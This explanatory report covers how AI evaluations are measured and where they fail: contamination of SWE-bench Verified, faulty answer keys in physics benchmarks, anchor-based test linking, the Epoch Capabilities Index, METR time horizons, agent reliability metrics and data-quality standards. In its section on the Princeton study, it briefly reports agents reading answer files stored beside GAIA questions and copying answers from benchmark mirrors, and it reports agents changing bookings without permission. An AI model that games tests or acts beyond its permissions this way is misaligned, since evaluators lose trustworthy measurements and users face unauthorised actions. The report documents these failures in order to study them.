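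A model that has seen the original repair can pass even a flawed test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning when the project had added it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month gain in the best score.

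To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some original repairs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

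OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but it built the benchmark it was criticising, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems that work on its own equipment, and that it made major improvements to its harness in February 2026. Its scores from before and after that change may therefore differ even for the same model.

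### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Unpublished questions reduce contamination, but their answer keys can still contain errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex harness, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 each.

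The organisers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They consulted the physicists who wrote those problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solution agreed with Astra's in every case. Most of the failures in the first marking were therefore errors in the key, as the formula above predicts for a model this accurate. No model solved the one remaining problem, which is to find the equation behind a given curve and depends partly on a loose reading of the prompt. The organisers also found two problems that did not specify a convention, and they accepted answers under each convention the models had used.

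With scores this high, the test can hardly separate the best systems. Astra solved all 46 problems that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, three problems that only one of them solved would all favour the same system one time in four by chance. Each system also attempted the full set only once.

A model can score low on a test that has little room left at the top, because the grader or the questions may be faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. On one of them, PHYBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 per cent, the lowest of three models. The grading program had rejected its answer of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ for a rope tension because the key gave the same quantity as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. With a better grader and without 13 flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.2 per cent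 and came first, though all three models were within 3 points of one another. On the three benchmarks built from public sources, the reviewers blamed the model in only four of 152 cases.

The new ranking is less certain than the rise in scores. On four of the six benchmarks, including PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing flawed questions from that group favours GPT-5.6 Sol, because flawed questions that only its rivals failed stay in the test. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions.

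An auditor who checks only the answers marked wrong also misses wrong answers that were marked right because they match an error in the answer key. The auditor can look for these by reviewing a random sample of the answers marked right.

### Linking two tests

Once questions wear out, evaluators have to replace them, and the new questions may be easier or harder than the old. Linking places scores from both versions on one scale. It usually relies on item response theory, the family of models that includes the earlier formula of ability ($a_j$) minus difficulty ($d_i$). Solved for the chance of success, that formula is

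$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j-d_i)}}.$$

*Psychometric Approach*, the documentation for a set of children's tests, explains that this is useful because, when the model holds, children can answer different questions and still receive comparable scores.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Each test therefore has an arbitrary zero, and someone who wants to compare two tests must find the shift between their zeros. Anchor items, here questions that appear in both tests, make this possible. With $m$ anchors, the shift is their average change in difficulty:

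$$k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(d_i^{\text{old}} - d_i^{\text{new}}\right), \qquad a_j^{\text{old}} = a_j^{\text{new}} + k.$$

Say the tax office writes a new test that keeps ten questions from the old one, and sets the new zero at the average difficulty of the added questions. The ten anchor questions have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, because the added questions are harder than the old ones. The shift between the scales is 0.8, so a new chatbot with an ability of 0.2 on the new scale has an ability of 1.0 on the old scale.

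Suppose two of the ten anchors have leaked into the training data of all the new chatbots, making each of those questions look 2 logits easier. The average difficulty of the anchors on the new scale drops from −0.3 to −0.7, and the shift rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Every new chatbot is now overrated by 0.4 logits. If a new chatbot's true chance of answering an old question correctly is 50 per cent, the chance calculated from the scale is $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60 per cent. Leaving the two leaked questions out of the chatbots' scores would not help, because the error is in the shift.

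The office can catch this mistake by comparing the anchors. Eight of them give a shift of 0.8 and the two leaked ones give 2.8, so the office could drop those two or use the median instead of the average. Neither method works if most of the anchors have leaked. If all ten had leaked and looked 2 logits easier, they would all give the same shift, and it would be wrong by 2 logits.

Chance adds further error, because evaluators have far fewer AI systems than an exam board has pupils. If 20 systems take each test and attempt each anchor once, the standard error of an anchor's difficulty is at best about 0.45 logits, and the standard error of the shift is 0.2. The shift's 95 per cent interval is about 0.4 logits either way, as large as the error from the two leaked questions. If the office links a new test every year, these errors accumulate, and the standard error of the total shift is about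 0.45 logits after five links.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the capability estimates of two models can be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark.

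The scale's zero and unit are both arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 at its medium setting 150. Epoch AI has since described 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new data arrive and warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. In an invented example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.8 before rescaling, GPT-5 has 2.6, and a newer model has 3.0, which gives the newer model 160 points. If a new benchmark raises the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.7, the 20 points between the two reference models cover a wider gap, and the newer model drops to about 157. Anyone who quotes an index score should therefore give its date.

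An early 2026 revision also changed what the scores mean. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index used to score each configuration of a model separately and now uses the model's best result across all settings. This gives buyers one number per model but favours models that were tested at many settings. If a model has five equally good settings and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

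The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues concede is not true. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different harnesses. If errors in a component benchmark's answer key keep scores below 100 per cent, the index will also understate the differences between the best models, because its curve assumes that scores can reach 100 per cent.

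Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection, arguing that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, unlike the Celsius scale, where a degree is the same amount of warming anywhere. If that is right, the index can show which of two models is better but not by how much. This matters because people use the index to measure how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's progress on the index had roughly doubled in speed. If a point near the top of the scale represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, the true acceleration is smaller than measured.

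Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that the scale is meaningful. Their capability scores explain 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is designed differently. This agreement does not prove that either scale has even steps, because both could be uneven in the same places.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its 50 per cent time horizon for a model is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

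$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

For each model, METR estimates the 50 per cent horizon, $h$, and the slope, $\beta$, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80 per cent horizon of 12 minutes.

The time horizon has a unit that anyone can understand, and METR does not need to link models through shared results. But time horizon scores still depend on which tasks are in the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 228 in the suite. METR also moved to a new harness, which had a smaller effect than the new tasks. The table shows how some of the estimates changed.

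| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All the new estimates except the one for GPT-4 version 1106 fall within the old 95 per cent intervals. But those intervals are wide, and comparisons between models changed a great deal. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of GPT-4 version 0314 before the revision and 61 times as long after it. The apparent improvement between the two GPT-4 versions almost disappeared. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days.

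In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent without any new test runs. By then the best models were also near the ceiling of the test suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the suite, cut this estimate to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the drop may only show how much a few tasks affect estimates near the ceiling. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

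METR raised the ceiling in November 2026 with an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Such tasks leave more room for improvement but bring back the problem of the tax advisers whose standards rose from one year to the next. Long tasks are also expensive to time. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

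Critics have questioned both the curve and the human times. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. METR has tried other curves, which changed the 50 per cent horizon for Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, much less than the horizon's uncertainty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports Lewis's objection that capability scales have uneven steps.

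METR averages human completion times over successful attempts only. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR, however, found in its own analysis that random errors tend to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks. Correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. The two corrections address different faults, so both may be needed. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, but all of them used the same tasks. METR's January revision, which changed the tasks, shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20 per cent.

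### What the remedies cost

Evaluators can slow contamination by hiding the questions, as METR does with most of its tasks and NIST does with its sequestered testbed. They must then pay for original questions and secure testing, and METR can use only hosts that agree not to store its data. Hidden questions still become too easy, and outsiders have a harder time finding errors in a hidden answer key. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions to CritPt, another physics benchmark, so physicists had to work out the answers themselves. Publishing the questions ends the protection. Chandra and colleagues have released their 50 problems in full, so a high score from a future model will be harder to interpret.

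Replacing old questions deals with both contamination and the ceiling, but it has to be done repeatedly. *PHYRD* (2026) presents a benchmark of 106 physics problems that is designed to grow as new research appears. It notes that each update requires rechecking the premises, reference solutions and scoring rules, and keeping a record of versions. New questions can also introduce errors in the answer key, and they shift the scale unless the evaluator links the versions. That link depends on old questions kept as anchors, which have had the most time to leak. A test designer can limit leaks while preserving the link by keeping the anchors hidden and replacing the other questions.

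Retesting old models on the new questions measures the shift directly, including any part caused by a new harness or grader. For METR, testing one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. It retested only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. AILuminate, which grades chatbots against reference systems, also depends on continued access to older models. An old model may also fail almost every question on a much harder test, in which case its score is little help in measuring the shift. Retesting does not remove contamination either, since a new model may have seen questions that the old one had not.

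None of these remedies corrects a bad answer key. Correcting one takes expert time. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems required more than 800 individual reviews. An evaluator with a small budget can start with the questions where the best models give the same answer and it differs from the key.

For the tax office, retesting is probably the best value. The office can write new questions and give them to last year's chatbot and this year's in the same week, with the same harness and grader. It can then compare the two without anchors. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to keep each dated version available for at least a year after replacing it.

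## Measuring the model: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Once the tax office can compare this year's chatbot with last year's on one scale, it still has to choose what to measure. The usual choice is accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right, but systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose agent A always completes the same 70 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 70 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both have an accuracy of 70 per cent. If each task is run five times, A completes the same 70 per cent of tasks all five times, whereas B has only a $0.7^5$, or 17 per cent, chance of completing any given task all five times. The office can learn which tasks A fails and give them to staff, but staff would have to check everything B does.

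B is the better agent if its results are easy to check and mistakes are harmless. B completes a task at least once in five tries 99.8 per cent of the time, while A stays at 70 per cent. But trying again does not help if an agent has already paid a refund to the wrong person.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics of system reliability to measure such differences. The metrics are in four groups, drawn from industries where failures can kill people.

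| Dimension | Question | Practice in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system behave the same way each time? | Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic. |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Carmakers test for sensor failures, and chemical engineers trace how a deviation spreads through a plant. |
| Predictability | Can people tell when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each. |
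| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. |

Engineers in these industries define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues offer metrics that evaluators can compute for now instead of estimating that probability, because they argue that nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an AI agent, which requests it will receive, or what the limits of its operating conditions are.

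Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, want those definitions settled for each system before anyone makes a claim about it. They would also count an agent as failing if it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, and as succeeding if it notices a gap in its evidence and asks a person for help. The Princeton accuracy figures depend on final answers and final database states, so the first case would usually count as a success and the second as a failure.

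### Accuracy rose faster than system reliability

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the group completed over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. The group used two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the airline tasks from tau-bench, a customer-service test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the remaining 26. The group set the temperature to zero where it could. For those models, most of the remaining variation comes from causes such as rounding differences on busy servers. Users who choose a higher temperature may see more variation.

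The final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The group's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed the same 15 models in November 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

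How far system reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability has less room to rise because its lowest score is already 0.69. The best accuracy closes 76 per cent of the gap between the worst accuracy and a perfect score, while the best reliability score closes 58 per cent of the equivalent gap. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by much less than in the raw figures.

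Scores from the preprint and the final version are also hard to compare, because the group repaired its harness in between. Before the repairs, agents working on GAIA could read the answers in a file stored beside the question, and many had looked them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name. The group closed these routes and added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

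### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its attempts, the score for that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The benchmark score is the average over tasks, which equals $1 - 4W$, where $W$ is the within-question variance from the earlier formulas, calculated from the observed success rates.

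The preprint mistakenly used a different formula, which divided a variance estimate meant for small samples by the largest variance possible at that success rate. With five runs, the ratio is always 1.25 unless all the results are the same, so every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the program changed to zero. Four readers noticed the error independently.

The corrected formula describes the five runs that took place, but it tends to overstate how consistent an agent will be on future runs. Agent B, with a 70 per cent chance of success on every task, has a true consistency of $(2 \times 0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. With five runs per task its expected score is 0.33, because the runs in a small sample often all agree, or nearly all agree, by chance. Evaluators can remove this bias by multiplying the variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by 5/4 before averaging over tasks, as long as they do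 not round negative task scores up to zero.

Consistency does not measure quality. On GAIA, the least accurate agent fails most questions every time. It answers only 12.9 per cent correctly, yet its outcome consistency is 0.84, as high as any agent's, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

Other metrics compare the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses across runs. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order matters if, for example, an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and then fails halfway through. But variety is an advantage in a brainstorming tool, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that its users may want to leave consistency out of the evaluation.

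### Robustness by testing

The robustness metrics compare accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with changes}}{\text{accuracy without changes}},\ 1\right).$$

An agent that falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20 to 18 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change. They rephrased each task in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations. They also renamed data fields and altered date formats, and they made software tools fail with errors such as timeouts.

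Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was mild. The program injected a fault into 20 per cent of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2 per cent of calls returned an error to the agent. An agent that made ten calls had about a one in five chance of meeting an error. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes testing agents at several levels of fault and of task change, which would show where performance starts to fall.

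Agents differed more in their sensitivity to wording. This test also has a weakness, because rewording a task can change how hard it is. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rephrased version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Accuracy gains from easier wordings on some tasks can offset losses on others, and because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't show any overall gain.

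### Robustness by proof

A test with five paraphrases cannot rule out a sixth that makes the agent fail. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, includes methods that can rule out every failure of a defined kind. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, empirical and formal methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers the use of formal methods, which prove a property mathematically. A typical property is that a network $f$ gives the same result for every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x_0$:

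$$f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ in every coordinate } i.$$

Consider a tiny network that takes two sensor readings, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and sounds an alarm if its output $y$ is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose each reading may be off by up to 0.1. Then $h_1$ is at least 0.1 and $h_2$ is at most 0.1, so $y$ is at least $2 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The alarm sounds for every pair in that range. Testing individual pairs could not establish this, because the range contains infinitely many.

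The same method fails if the readings may be off by 0.14. It gives a lower limit of −0.14 for $y$, although the true minimum is 0.04. The limit is too low because the method combines the worst value of $h_1$ with the worst value of $h_2$, and no single pair of readings produces both. An exact method finds the true minimum by treating each hidden unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. Two units have four combinations and 300 units have up to $2^{300}$, but good solvers skip most of them. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved properties of the networks in a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each of which had 300 hidden units.

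A large language model has billions of parameters, so exact methods have too many cases to check. Simple limits become looser with each layer until they are useless.

A faster solver would not be enough, because nobody has a good mathematical description of the inputs or of the result. "I want to cancel my subscription" and "please end my plan" mean the same thing but share hardly any words, while "do not cancel" differs only slightly from "do cancel". No distance $\varepsilon$ includes all the paraphrases and excludes the opposites. Listing acceptable wordings does not solve this, since a 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions. Two good answers can also use different words, so the proof would need an exact rule for when answers agree. An agent's answers also depend on websites and tools outside the model.

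Even where a proof is possible, it covers only the chosen inputs and distance, and it shows that the output is stable, not that the output is correct. If the alarm in the example should have stayed silent, the network is provably wrong across the whole range.

### Predictability: calibration and the Brier score

If an agent can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, the tax office can have it pass them to staff. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and then calculated three metrics.

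Calibration error measures whether the confidence is right on average. The evaluator sorts $N$ tasks into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's mean confidence $\bar c_b$ with its success rate $\bar y_b$, where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in the group:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result. Discrimination is the chance that a completed task received higher confidence than a failed one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on discrimination.

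Suppose three agents each complete seven tasks out of ten.

| Confidence the agent states | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the seven successes, 20% on the three failures | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 95% on every task | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

The agent that always states 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show staff which three tasks to check. The agent with two levels of confidence has a larger calibration error, yet staff could find all its failures by checking the tasks it rated at 20 per cent. Its Brier score is far better because that metric reflects both calibration and discrimination.

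In the study, newer models were better calibrated, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and sometimes got worse. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.5 Flash with an accuracy of about 80 per cent on both GAIA and tau-bench, but a discrimination of 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on tau-bench, so its confidence is barely better than chance for finding its mistakes. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash is less accurate on GAIA, at 46.7 per cent, but has a discrimination of 0.77.

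Errors in the answer key make agents look overconfident. Suppose an agent states 90 per cent confidence on each of 50 tasks and completes 45 of them. If the key wrongly rejects 20 of those 45, the measured success rate falls to 50 per cent and the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.40. When the group left out the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

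The comment to NIST also suggests that such errors may distort reliability metrics more than they distort accuracy. The figures for two Gemini models don't clearly support this. Without the faulty tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by 19 points and its predictability score by 0.22, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by 12 points and its predictability score by 0.08.

### Safety

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. An AI judge reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as changing a booking without permission. Each task with a violation gets a weight for its worst one: 0.25 if the severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The score is

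$$1 - (\text{share of tasks with a violation}) \times (\text{average weight of those tasks}).$$

If an agent commits five minor violations and one severe violation in 100 tasks, the average weight is 0.375 and the score is $1 - 0.06 \times 0.375$, or about 0.98. An agent with only nine minor violations gets the same score. The weights therefore treat one severe violation, such as deleting a database, as equal to four minor ones, which few companies would accept. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters, but such disasters can still go unnoticed in the safety score itself.

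The most recent models broke far fewer rules on tau-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but the test is too small to show how rare. If an agent committed no severe violations in its 130 attempts (five runs of 26 tasks), and those attempts were independent, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. Such a test could not come close to confirming a rate as low as aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. GPT-4o, which judged the runs, may also have missed violations, as AI judges did in Im's customer-service study.

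### What the scores add to accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their four dimensions as independent of capability. This is true in the sense that two agents can have the same accuracy but different consistency, as agents A and B do. A critic might reply that capable agents will become reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but consider it irrelevant to current ones.

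Accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be, even when accuracy is well below 100 per cent. An agent with accuracy $a$ has an average outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is zero at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.81 at 95 per cent. Above 50 per cent, a developer can therefore raise the minimum just by raising accuracy.

Calibration can improve in the same way. An agent that always states 95 per cent confidence has a calibration error of 0.45 if its accuracy is 50 per cent and 0.05 if its accuracy is 90 per cent, but in both cases its stated confidence does not help distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes.

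The dashboard's figures show how much this matters in practice. The table gives rank correlations for the 15 agents. The middle column compares each score with accuracy, using averages over the two benchmarks. The last column compares the agents' order on GAIA with their order on tau-bench. (The tau-bench scores come from subtracting the GAIA results from the dashboard's averages, so they are approximate.)

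| Score | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation between GAIA and tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.95 |
| Overall system reliability | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Predictability (Brier) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Robustness to wording | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The overall score tracks accuracy more closely than ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability in Ren and colleagues' study of safetywashing. The main cause is the predictability score, which on the dashboard is one minus the Brier score. Ren and colleagues had already found that the Brier score tracks accuracy closely in chat models.

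The scores that differ most from accuracy also agree least between the two benchmarks. The most extreme is robustness to wording, where an agent's rank on GAIA does not predict its rank on tau-bench. With only 15 agents, any correlation below about 0.5 could be due to chance, and so could many of the differences between rows. But the sample is large enough to show strong agreement, since accuracy ranks the agents almost identically on both benchmarks.

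Noise explains part of the disagreement. If the within-question variance is 0.1, the robustness ratio from 130 attempts has a standard error of about 0.05 for an agent that is 80 per cent accurate and about 0.2 for one that is 20 per cent accurate. On tau-bench, all the agents score between about 0.8 and 1 for robustness to wording.

The rest may reflect real differences between the tasks. An agent that misreads a request on tau-bench still has only a few tools to choose from, whereas on GAIA the same mistake can lead it to run the wrong web search. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall score of 0.89 on tau-bench, among the best, but 0.79 on GAIA, where seven agents score higher. Its consistency falls from 0.84 to 0.61. Each benchmark also used its own harness, and a different harness might have changed the ranking again.

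In its comment on NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, the Princeton group asked NIST to add system reliability. The draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with tests under changed conditions and a record of the agent's confidence. It also asks evaluators to publish a separate score for each dimension and to state whether a person will review the agent's work. Accuracy of 90 per cent may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone.

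The correlations support reporting separate scores, because an average dominated by accuracy hides the measures that add new information. But they give a buyer little reason to expect that a robustness or consistency score from one benchmark will apply to other work. The tax office would probably learn more from running 30 of its own tasks five times each, in both careful and careless wording, than from an agent's rank on either leaderboard.

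## Measuring the quality of data

Faults in the data a model learns from can become faults in the model, so NSCAI asked for metrics of data as well as of models. With good data metrics, the tax office could judge a chatbot partly by the data its supplier trained it on, before asking it any questions.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

The main international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC 5259, or ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). Its first five parts divide the work as follows:

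- Part 1 (2024) gives an overview, terms and examples.
- Part 2 (2024) defines quality characteristics and ways to measure them.
- Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. SGS, a testing company, offers certification against it.
- Part 4 (2024) describes a process for achieving data quality.
- Part 5 (2025) covers how an organisation directs and oversees that work, according to Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC 5259-5*.

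Part 2 lists 23 characteristics in four groups. Five are inherent in the data: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness (whether the data are of the right age). Three depend on the computer system that holds the data, such as availability, and six depend on both, such as traceability. The nine additional characteristics include balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Each organisation chooses the ones that suit its task. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) points out that *data quality* as a whole is not a measurable quantity. Evaluators therefore measure its characteristics one by one.

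Most of the metrics have the same simple form, according to Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*:

$$X = \frac{A}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and $A$ is the number that meet it. Suppose the tax office wants to train a program to sort taxpayers' messages, and has ten labelled examples. An expert has relabelled them as a check.

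| Message | Region | Year | Label | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 2026 | refund | refund |
| 2 | North | 2026 | refund | refund |
| 3 | South | 2025 | refund | payment |
| 4 | missing | 2026 | refund | refund |
| 5 | North | 2021 | refund | refund |
| 6 | South | 2026 | payment | payment |
| 7 | North | missing | refund | refund |
| 8 | missing | 2025 | payment | payment |
| 9 | North | 2026 | refund | fraud |
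| 10 | South | 2022 | fraud | fraud |

Region, year and label make 30 cells, of which 27 are filled, so value completeness is 90 per cent. Record completeness, the share of messages with no empty cell, is 70 per cent. Label accuracy is 80 per cent, because eight labels match the expert's. If the office needs messages from 2025 or later, currentness is 7/9, or 78 per cent. Part 2's balance metrics mostly concern images, but a simple equivalent for these messages is the size of the smallest category divided by that of the largest, which is 1/7.

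The currentness figure leaves out message 7, whose year is missing. An office that counted it as out of date would report 70 per cent from the same data. Jung and colleagues found many such gaps in the standards. For example, the standards define accuracy as the share of accurate values but do not explain how to decide whether a value is accurate. Two laboratories can therefore follow the same standard and get different scores on the same data.

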